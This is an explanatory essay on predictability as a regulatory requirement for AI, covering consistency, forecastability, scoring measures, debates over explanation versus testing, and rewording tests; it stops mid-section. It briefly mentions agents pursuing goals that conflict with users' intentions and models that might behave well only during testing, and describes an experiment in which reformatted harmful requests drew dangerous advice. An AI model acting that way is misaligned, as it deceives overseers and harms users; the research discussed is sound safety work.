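# Predictable Behaviour as a Regulatory Requirement for AI Models

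## Two senses of predictability, and how they differ from interpretability

The predictability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people can know in advance how it will behave. The term covers two properties. Consistency means behaving the same way despite changes that should not matter, such as rewording a request, running it again or updating the software. Forecastability is how well someone can predict whether the system will succeed or fail on a given case. Both concern behaviour that an outsider can observe, whereas interpretability means understanding how the system's internal workings turn inputs into outputs.

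Regulators have reason to care about the difference, because both kinds of knowledge are hard to get with current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of general-purpose models as poorly understood. It also finds that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risks after release.

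### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed until the developer changes them. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model.

The model extends the user's input text, called a prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the scores are converted into probabilities, and the software picks one token and adds it to the text. Each choice becomes part of the input for all later ones, so two answers that at first differ by a single word can reach different conclusions.

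A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters each choice. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "approve" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "approve" 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 100%, and software set to "temperature zero" always selects that token. At higher temperatures, the software uses a random number generator to choose. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and an operator who reuses a seed can replay the same random choices.

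A model may give different outputs for the same input even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, which should make it repeat itself exactly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran their tests at temperature zero wherever the provider exposed the setting. They attributed the remaining variation to the serving stack, which is the hardware, software and settings through which a provider runs a model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can alter the result, and the way a server groups and schedules its work can change with the number of requests it is handling.

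The public usually uses a model as part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Someone who tests a product is testing a model snapshot, a serving stack and the surrounding software together, and the provider can change any of them.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as browsers or databases. Developers build one by wrapping a model in software that passes its outputs to the tools and feeds the results back into the prompt. This means its behaviour can vary in more ways. Two runs can reach the same result through different actions and at different cost, and a mistake may delete a file or issue a wrong refund, whereas a chatbot would only have produced a wrong sentence.

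### Consistency, forecastability and their neighbours

A consistency test compares outputs with one another, so it requires no correct answer, but someone must judge which changes to the input should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as two wordings of one request. By contrast, a good system should respond to a symptom added to a medical question. Forecastability requires a standard of success and also depends on the forecaster. An engineer with a year of test records may foresee failures that surprise a new customer.

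The two properties correspond loosely to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having learned something that one could learn, and more observation reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, and no amount of observation removes it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a die, since a person can know exactly how a die works and still be unable to predict the next roll. A model whose answers change from run to run has some of this randomness. Consistency makes a model easier to predict, but people can still fail to predict a perfectly consistent model if they have not seen how it treats a particular kind of case. Some inconsistency is harmless, since a model might word its answer differently on each run and still be certain to get it right.

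Knowing a system's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, is not enough to answer either question. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that always fails on certain tasks and an agent that fails at random can have the same accuracy. They divide reliability into four dimensions and define their terms more narrowly than we did above. Their "consistency" refers to repeated runs under identical conditions, while tolerance of rewording counts as "robustness". "Predictability" refers only to how well the agent's stated confidence tracks its results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the word in the same narrow sense. This sense excludes forecasts by human experts or separate programs, which may be the forecasts a regulator most wants.

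The fourth dimension, safety, concerns how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They also warn that an agent can do well on the other three dimensions, being consistent, robust and well aware of its own limits, while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's intentions.

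### A measure of unpredictability

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) give a formal account of forecastability in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, the journal version of a 2023 preprint with the same title. They begin with validity, written V, which stands for any measurable outcome that people care about, such as whether an answer is correct, a car arrives safely or a text breaks a content policy. Forecasting validity is less ambitious than forecasting behaviour. A passenger in a self-driving car does not need to know every braking point in advance, and a couple who ask a model to write their wedding invitation may prefer to be surprised by the wording.

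Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which completes 62.5% of its journeys successfully. One car does worse as roads become more winding, another does worse as fog thickens, and the performance of two more depends on both conditions. The results of the last two don't fit any simple function of bends and fog. A passenger with a map and a weather report can therefore make useful forecasts for only four of the cars, even though all six have the same average performance.

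To turn this into a number, take a distribution E of cases, where each case combines a task instance i, a system s and a user u. The unpredictability Q of validity over those cases is

Q = min over p̂ in F of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here p̂ is a forecaster that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of a case, and v is the outcome that follows. The scoring rule S assigns a loss to the gap between forecast and outcome, and 𝔼 averages that loss over the distribution of cases and any randomness in the outcomes. The minimum is taken over a chosen family F of forecasters, all of which must stay within some budget for training and evaluation. Unpredictability is therefore the lowest expected loss that any forecaster in the family can reach, and it depends on which family is chosen. If forecasters may use only one feature of a journey, the car that has trouble on bends is easy to predict,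 but the cars that respond to both bends and fog become predictable only when forecasters may use two.

Zhou and colleagues require the scoring rule to be strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by reporting the true probability. A common choice is the Brier score, the mean squared forecast error:

B = (1/N) Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

Here, fₜ is the forecast probability that the system succeeds on case t, and oₜ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

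In a hypothetical case, two systems each receive 100 application forms, 20 of them handwritten, and each reads 80 correctly. One, the typed-only system, reads every typed form correctly and fails on every handwritten one. A forecaster who notices this assigns a probability of a correct reading of 1 to typed forms and 0 to handwritten forms, and gets a perfect Brier score of 0.

The erratic system fails at random, with a one-in-five chance on any form. Nothing about a form helps the forecaster, so the best available forecast is 0.8 every time. On the 80 successes the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, and on the 20 failures it is 0.8², or 0.64. The average over 100 forms is 0.16, which equals 0.8 × 0.2. No other forecast improves on it, because the expected score for any forecast f is

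0.8(1 − f)² + 0.2f² = 0.16 + (f − 0.8)²

and the last term vanishes only when f is 0.8.

The gap between 0 and 0.16 determines how much checking an office must do. With the typed-only system, it can send the 20 handwritten forms to a clerk and trust the rest. With the erratic system, a clerk must check all 100 forms to catch every error. Yet the forecast of 0.8 for the erratic system is perfectly calibrated, meaning that claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The forecast lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure calibration and discrimination separately.

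A system can be consistent and still be hard to forecast on new inputs. Suppose the erratic system instead failed on the same 20 forms every time, because of an accidental pattern in the scanned pixels that no forecaster in the family could detect. A tester who ran the batch twice would find the system perfectly consistent. Someone with the records of the first run could forecast the second without error, but someone forecasting a new batch would still score 0.16. The score for new forms would fall to 0 only if the family were widened to include a program that could detect the pixel pattern.

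A low Brier score also doesn't mean that a system works well. If a system gets every form wrong, a forecaster who always predicts an error has a score of 0. The score can also be low because failures are rare. A system that fails at random on 1% of forms scores 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, although nobody can tell which forms it will misread. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider validity and unpredictability together. They define a validity envelope as the largest part of the distribution of cases in which expected validity stays above a chosen minimum and forecast loss stays below a chosen maximum. For the typed-only system, that envelope would be the typed forms.

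Zhou and colleagues give incorrect values in one of their illustrations, which concerns a classifier that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. The illustration measures predictability as the share of cases in which the best forecaster correctly calls success or failure. They give a value of 0.20 for a classifier that picks a department at random. That classifier is wrong four times in five, so a forecaster who always says "wrong" is right in 80% of cases, and the value should be 0.80. They give 0.70 for a classifier that sends everything to a department responsible for 15% of complaints, but always saying "wrong" is right in 85% of cases there. Their broader point still holds, because a forecaster who reads the complaints may be able to improve on 85% for the constant classifier but cannot do better than 80% for the random one.

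### Why a forecast is not an explanation

An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, and it may or may not reflect the system's internal workings. Zhou and colleagues place explainable AI after the event, since people use it to find what led to a decision and to provide a justification when something goes wrong. A forecast is made before the event and may not require running the system. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, Zhou and colleagues care less about whether someone can explain the failure afterwards than about whether someone could have anticipated it.

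Interpretability research tries to model the mechanism that leads from input to output, while predictability research needs to model only how the features of a case relate to the system's chance of success. Those features can include information the system never receives, such as whether stronger systems fail on the same case.

A system can be easy to interpret even when its failures are hard to predict, and the reverse is also possible. Anyone can explain a classifier that gives every complaint the same label. But to predict where it will fail, a forecaster has to know which department each complaint belongs to, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve. The forecast for the typed-only system would be perfect even if the system were a neural network that no one understood.

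Explanations can nonetheless help with prediction. Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the system's actual decision process, and simulatability is how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 2026). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) connects the two experimentally. A model answers a question, for instance about a heart disease case, and explains its answer. A separate predictor model then uses the explanation to guess how the first model would answer a related question with altered details. For every model in the study, the explanations contained information useful for this prediction. However, the predictor was guessing what the model would answer, not whether the answer would be right.

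Evidence from human forecasters is less encouraging. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 people examples from a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. Some participants saw heatmaps or bar charts of each word's importance, and others saw no explanation. All of them then predicted how the program would label new sentences. Heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than bar charts with the same information did, but the format had no detectable effect on how often people predicted correctly. Adding random noise to the word scores made predictions worse, yet the program felt just as predictable. With only 25 people assigned to each version of the experiment, the study could have missed a modest benefit from explanations, and the program was far simpler than a language model. Still, the result is a reason for regulators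 to score people's forecasts against outcomes instead of asking them how predictable a system feels.

A regulator can ask a developer to explain how a model reaches its outputs, either by describing its internal workings or by giving reasons for particular decisions. The regulator can also ask for evidence that the model will behave as expected, including how consistent it is and how well people can forecast its failures.

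## Arguments for regulating behaviour and arguments for requiring explanations

Much of this debate began with medical software and with programs that score job applicants, borrowers and defendants. Writers who favour evidence of behaviour hold that people may rely on a system nobody understands if careful testing shows that it works. Some opponents doubt that testing can show this, at least for current AI. Others hold that a person who is refused a loan is owed reasons, however well the system works.

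### Medicines without a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for testing over explanation in a 2019 essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. London argues that people expect experts to explain themselves because experts in some fields know the causes at work. A structural engineer, for example, can explain why a bridge will stand by referring to the loads, the materials and the ground. Medicine often lacks such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

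London next argues that explanations can mislead when causal knowledge is incomplete. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and retinol developed more cancer, and died more often, than those who did not take them. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice", and that trust should rest on empirical testing where causal knowledge is incomplete.

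This proposal is stricter than approving any system that passes a test. Regulators would limit each system to the specific tasks it has been validated for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would look for circumstances in which the system becomes inaccurate and compare it with existing care in prospective trials, which follow new patients over time. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

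London also discusses a case that critics use against this view, in which a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The data supported the prediction, but only because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed less care would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the mistake was to ask a question that could not be answered from the data, and that developers should validate a system for the exact decision it will inform. This is a good reply, but explanation is still useful. An accuracy test on the hospital's old records would have missed the problem, and a prospective trial might have found it only after harming someone. A doctor reading the model could notice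 the odd rule before any patient was at risk.

The comparison with medicines has other limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. They add that aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature, whereas people decide how an algorithm works. A single snapshot of a model is as fixed as a molecule, so a trial of it can fairly be compared to a drug trial. But the results may not apply to the next snapshot, which may be released before a long trial of the first has finished.

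Even an unchanged system can become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly treats doubtful scans as more worrying when the patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep steering people there towards unnecessary surgery. Doctors would struggle to notice the error, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like a patient whom surgery has saved.

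Open-ended use is a bigger problem for the comparison. A drug trial has a defined condition, a dose and an outcome to measure, and London's safeguards depend on AI systems having equally specific tasks. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed set of tasks. A regulator can infer little about its advice on drug doses from evidence that it summarises hospital letters well. Some users also deliberately search for wordings that make chatbots misbehave, which has no parallel with drugs. The analogy therefore supports approving a fixed snapshot of a model for a stated use much more strongly than approving a general-purpose model for whatever its users ask of it.

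### Interpretability as a means, and trust in a reliable process

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) questions whether interpretability is the right thing to demand, and argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. It might refer to understanding a prediction, the process that caused it or the reasons that justify it, and a person can understand one of these without understanding the others. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, reproduces its comparison between describing a signal's path through a neural network and answering a question about one's reasons with an account of one's neurons firing, which could be true without justifying anything.

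Krishnan's second argument is that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justification or preventing discrimination. If so, they should state the goal and consider every way of reaching it. A regulator worried about discrimination could compare a lender's decisions across groups without examining the model's internal workings. Grote (2023) similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it undermines efforts to make sure a model works on new patients and to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

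The best reply is to name a goal that only an explanation can serve, as Kate Vredenburgh tries to do in the argument described below. Krishnan's complaint about vagueness also applies to the alternative, since "predictable" has several meanings. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a positive account of when people may trust a system they cannot inspect. They call it computational reliabilism, after the philosophical theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may trust a dose because the program is reliable, even if no one can retrace the calculation. In the formal version, the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be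 trustworthy than the next results of an unreliable system whose earlier successes were luck:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier success by luck)

This inequality sets no minimum standard, because a system only slightly better than luck would satisfy it. For practical guidance, Durán and Jongsma adopt four "reliability indicators" from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers check results against known solutions and experimental data, test whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model's simplifications, look at the record of earlier successes and failures, and draw on expert judgement. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning more broadly.

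Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency does not achieve its own aim. To explain an opaque algorithm, researchers often build a second program that produces, for example, a heatmap of the factors behind a diagnosis. But a doctor then needs a reason to believe that the heatmap is accurate, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a strong argument against explanations added after the fact, but it does not apply to a model simple enough to read directly. Researchers can also test whether the second program predicts the first one's behaviour on new cases, although this again bases trust on reliability.

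Véliz and colleagues note that Durán and Jongsma elsewhere call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Durán and Jongsma reply in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that their theory is an alternative to transparency. They also say that trust comes in degrees and that others may add indicators, such as measures of a system's uncertainty.

Durán and Jongsma argue that an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its result without justifying any particular action. Suppose an algorithm correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first. Véliz and colleagues worry about systems that build in such value judgements without disclosing them. If an opaque program recommends chemotherapy,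 the patient can't tell whether the recommendation favours a longer life over less pain. Durán and Jongsma want systems to rank several treatments and doctors to discuss the risks and the patient's values. That gives the patient a choice, but the ranking may still contain a value judgement that neither the patient nor the doctor can see.

### From tested cases to untested ones

The arguments for regulating behaviour all assume that testing can establish reliability. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) denies this for current AI. It argues that lawmakers have mistaken benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule, for something like car crash tests.

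Engineers can generalise from a crash test because they have a theory of how velocity, acceleration and construction affect the damage. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, they expect it to withstand one at any lower speed. No comparable theory exists for large neural networks. Developers train them to match statistical patterns in vast amounts of data, and a model may pass a test through a shortcut, a pattern that happens to accompany the right answers in the test but not elsewhere. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee good behaviour on untested cases or put a reliable limit on the risk, because nobody knows which variables affect the output.

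They support the argument with an experiment on AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests that its makers based on government regulations and company policies. A model scores well by refusing. The researchers took 10 requests from each of 16 categories, including self-harm and drug smuggling, and produced 20 versions of each, changing only the instructions and formatting around the harmful content, for instance by switching a word from lower to upper case. Eleven language models each answered every version once, giving 35,200 responses, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response was a refusal.

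Some models refused a request in one format and gave dangerous advice in another. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by 20%. In the typical model, 11 of 45 pairs of versions differed by more than chance would easily explain. Twenty versions would form 190 pairs, while ten form 45, so this calculation seems to leave out some versions. Each version was also run only once, so some of the variation could come from randomness in the models rather than from the formatting. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and all eleven models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

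Other evidence supports the worry that benchmark results may not predict how a model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous responses during more than 300,000 real interactions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five safety benchmarks and finds that a model's score depends on the testing procedure.

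This evidence does not establish that benchmarks cannot support regulation. If a model's refusal rate ranges from 85% to 90% as the formatting changes, a regulator still has good reason to prefer it to one that refuses half the time. Testers should use many versions of the test and report the spread, because a single score is too precise. The variation is more worrying when one failure could be catastrophic or when a hostile user can try version after version, because the worst case then matters more than the average.

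Testers can also generalise from tested cases to untested ones without a theory of causes. Pollsters question a random sample to estimate how millions of people will vote, without knowing why each person votes as they do. A tester who draws cases at random from a system's real workload can estimate its failure rate in the same way. The drug trials London cites likewise measure an effect without a theory of it. Such measurements answer the claim that nobody can quantify the risk without knowing the mechanism, but only while future cases resemble the sampled ones. Benchmark questions are seldom a random sample of real use, and new users, new tasks and deliberate attacks all change the cases a system faces.

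*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes repairing benchmarks rather than rejecting them. It examines AIR 2024, the benchmark Stanovsky and colleagues used, and criticises it for testing models in single exchanges, outside the settings where people use them. It recommends reporting scores with a margin of uncertainty, weighting them by how common each problem is in practice, and adding a safety factor when using them to predict behaviour after release. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that developers supplement or replace benchmark scores with a structured argument that the deployed system is safe.

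Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate AI by area of application. In high-risk areas such as medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and legal decisions, a human would have to take part in every decision, and auditors would examine the system's real outputs instead of its test scores. The researchers call for work on interfaces that keep the human expert from approving outputs without scrutiny. In lower-risk areas such as summarising text, generating images and recommending content, companies would have to give clear warnings, much as US law requires labels on hazardous household substances. Officials could sort applications into the two tiers without following the technical details of each model.

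The plan is easy to understand, and auditing real outputs avoids the gap between a test and actual use. But an audit still provides evidence of behaviour, and that evidence arrives after the system has begun to affect people. The plan also relies heavily on human oversight, although Véliz and colleagues point out that people tend to trust automated advice too much. Overseers need some idea of when the system is likely to fail to intervene well, which is a problem of forecastability. General-purpose chatbots are hard to place in either tier, since one person may use the same product to summarise a report and to ask about suicide. A warning label would be a weak response to the dangerous answers in the researchers' own experiment.

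### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks many institutions don't need opaque models. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for the US Senate, Rudin (2023) distinguishes two kinds of problem. Recognising images or speech and generating language involve raw data and benefit from very complex models. Predicting whether a borrower will default or a released prisoner will reoffend usually involves tabular data, like that in a spreadsheet, and the outcomes are uncertain. For problems of the second kind, Rudin argues, a model small enough to fit on an index card can be as accurate as a deep neural network.

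One example is 2HELPS2B, a score that Rudin's laboratory developed with neurologists to predict seizures in critically ill patients. A doctor adds points for features of the patient's brain activity and looks up the total in a table of risks. Rudin reports that the score is as accurate as any opaque model anyone could build from the same data. In another case, the organisers of a 2018 competition asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it, because they thought an accurate interpretable model was impossible. Later algorithms produced an accurate interpretable model that fits on an index card.

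Rudin argues that institutions should not use a black-box model for decisions that deeply affect someone's life unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be built. This rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions, with exceptions where a model is always right or a person can easily check the answer. Rudin rejects the compromise of keeping a black-box model and explaining it afterwards, because such explanations often misrepresent how the model works.

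London's charge of lethal prejudice does not apply to Rudin's rule, which never requires anyone to accept a less accurate model. The remaining dispute is a factual one about how often an interpretable model can match an opaque one, and researchers can settle it case by case by building both and testing them on the same new data. Rudin's rule would put the burden of proof on the seller of an opaque model, who would have to show that an interpretable one does worse and could not simply say that they had not tried to build one.

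The rule is much less useful for language models. Rudin accepts that language generation benefits from complexity. Some interpretable networks exist for images, including one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical examples of each species. But Savulescu, Babic and Cohen (2026) note that simple models, which they praise where developers can build them, are hard to produce for text and images. The rule could still prevent a bank from using a chatbot for loan decisions when a scorecard would work equally well.

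In the same statement, Rudin calls for careful tests of high-stakes algorithms and publication of the results, and does not treat readability as a substitute for testing. The statement gives a case in which inspection and error rates both mattered. After a judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its DNA analysis software, experts raised concerns about its accuracy and the office eventually stopped using the software. A later ruling cited estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50% for some samples with DNA from four or more people.

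### Reasons that people are owed

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes a case for explanations that would hold even if tests were perfect. It argues that a right exists when it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which covers the abilities people need to influence the rules that govern them, plan their conduct around those rules, and challenge mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that hold power over people who cannot reasonably avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers.

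To plan, people need causal information. A loan applicant, for example, needs to know which changes in their finances usually lead to repaid loans and how the lender's rules treat those changes. To challenge a decision or comment on a proposed rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh doesn't require an account of every calculation behind an individual decision.

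Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing is not enough without an explanation, because people may not recognise what the evidence means. Several employers rejected Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder, for jobs he was qualified to do. He never got an explanation, but a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants have no lawyer in the family to recognise what such a score might mean. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score may not know that the employer was using it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

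Regulators could answer that they will audit hiring systems so that applicants don't have to investigate decisions themselves. Audits would protect many people, including those who would never complain, but they would not tell an applicant how to qualify next time or help anyone whose case they missed. Suppose a regulator certifies that a screening program wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants and always gives the same file the same score. A rejected applicant may be among the 3% but has no way to show it. Running the program again will only repeat the result, so a consistent decision can be impossible to contest.

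A simple explanation of how an algorithm works can help people challenge its mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm assumed that each person had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. If a farm worker earned $26,000 during 13 fortnights of harvest and nothing in the other 13, it would assign $1,000 to every fortnight and wrongly flag the worker for hiding earnings while claiming benefits. It would make this mistake every time. A seasonal worker who learned the averaging rule could see the error and explain it to an official. A regulator could have found the same error by comparing debt notices with payslips, but the people receiving the notices needed to know the rule to defend themselves.

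The hardest part of Vredenburgh's case is finding a workable form of explanation. Detailed explanations may be too complex for people to use, simple ones may leave out what matters, and personal ones would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules, with free help from experts in using it. An institution could keep a complex algorithm for making decisions and use a simpler approximation to explain them. Vredenburgh and Rudin disagree sharply about this use of approximations. If the approximation matches the real system in 95% of cases, it gives a false account of the other 5%, and people with unusual circumstances may be over-represented in that group.

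Vredenburgh and Savulescu and colleagues disagree about what an explanation must contain. A motivating reason is what actually moved the decision-maker, while a normative reason is what would justify the decision. If a bank turns down a borrower because of their postcode but cites their debts, it has given a possible justification and concealed its motive. Savulescu and colleagues think effective explanations should give motivating reasons, and that explanations added after the fact give normative ones at most. Vredenburgh thinks people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing its motives, as long as they know its rules.

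Other philosophers doubt that self-advocacy supports such a general right. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that the criteria for some decisions can only be discovered while making them, and that requiring true, independently checkable explanations would make those decisions worse. They think people are sometimes owed a full explanation, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. According to the MINT research group's summary of their 2025 paper, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a general right, but one that is not specific to machines. It argues that people are owed an explanation of any choice that significantly affects them and that they do not understand, whoever or whatever makes it.

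### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Better data would resolve several of these disputes. Researchers can measure whether simple models perform as well as complex ones, whether test scores predict performance after release, and whether an explanation is faithful to the model it describes. They can also measure how often inspecting a model's internal workings reveals faults that tests missed, which matters especially if a model could behave well only during testing.

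Failure rates cannot settle whether someone who loses a job or a benefit is owed a reason. Two people could agree on every measurement of a hiring program and still disagree, because one thinks applicants are owed only an accurate decision and the other thinks they must also be able to challenge it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reasons for explainability based on outcomes and those based on fair procedure. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) base explanation rights in court on the value of being able to contest a decision.

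A regulator can impose both requirements, since they serve different purposes. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines two checklists for governments buying AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. Both call for monitoring the system's results, documenting how the whole system works, and explaining individual decisions. The article also notes that an explanation is sometimes the wrong remedy. If someone doubts the result of a COVID test based on the sound of their voice, a list of vocal features is of little use to them, and an ordinary COVID test would help more.

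*Accuracy is not all you need!* suggests a way to combine the requirements when no one can explain the model. It recommends that institutions avoid systems that largely replace human decisions and leave people to check the outputs. They may use an opaque system in a supporting role, even for high-risk decisions, if the person responsible can still explain the decision. For example, a welfare officer might use an opaque program to choose which files to review first, then read each file and give reasons based on the rules. Tests would show whether the program selects the right files, and the claimant could dispute the officer's reasons. The arrangement fails if the officer accepts the program's suggestion and writes a justification afterwards. A regulator could check for this by adding known errors to the program's suggestions and counting how many the officers catch.

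## Does a model give the same answer when the question is reworded?

Stanovsky and colleagues' experiment on dangerous requests was a rewording test, which checks whether a model's behaviour changes when only the wording of a request changes. Consistency across wordings may be the most obvious kind to ask for, since people phrase the same question differently. But the result depends on how the tester grades the answers and on who decides whether two wordings mean the same thing.

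### How a rewording test works

A tester writes several versions of each question in a set, usually with the help of a language model. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite questions about facts and mathematics, and discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.

The tester then checks that the versions are equivalent, often with an entailment model, a program that estimates whether one text follows from another. If each of two texts follows from the other, they should mean the same. Faghih and colleagues ran this check in both directions and also asked GPT-4.1-mini whether each version requested exactly the same information as the original.

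Next, the tester gives every version to the same model snapshot with the same settings, usually at a temperature of zero. Since that setting does not remove all randomness, a careful tester also repeats the original wording to see how often the answer changes without any rewording. Finally, the tester labels each answer, for example with the chosen option or as "correct", and compares the labels.

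One way to compare them is the performance spread, a measure from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. If Aₖ is the model's accuracy on wording k, then

spread = max Aₖ − min Aₖ

Answer agreement is the share of pairs of wordings of the same question that get the same answer. Suppose a chatbot answers five multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings:

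| Question | Correct answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | B | D |
| 4 | D | D | A | D |
| 5 | A | B | A | A |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The spread is zero, because the chatbot gets four of the five questions right with each wording. But agreement is only 60%. Each question has three pairs of wordings, and the answers agree in all three pairs for questions 1 and 2 and in one pair for each of the others, which makes 9 pairs out of 15. Someone who asks question 3, 4 or 5 in a randomly chosen wording has a one-in-three chance of a wrong answer.

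Accuracy also hides changes among wrong answers. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, point out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer looks no different from one that gives a new wrong answer to each wording. Their index uses the model's probabilities instead of its accuracy. If x₁ to x_N are the wordings of a question, yⱼ is the model's response to xⱼ and Lⱼ is the length of that response in tokens, the sensitivity for that question is

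ψ = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) | log [ P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ] |

POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "yes" to two wordings, with a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. Then ψ is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, so the index can reveal instability even when the answer stays the same. A tester needs access to the model's probabilities to compute it. Chatterjee and colleagues used it on eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In multiple-choice questions, changes of layout had the most effect, while in open-ended tasks paraphrasing usually did.

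### Early results

Sclar and colleagues studied formatting alone. They wrote rules that generate plausible prompt layouts by changing separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering. Small changes sometimes had large effects. In a task that asked LLaMA-2-7B to sort short passages by type of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

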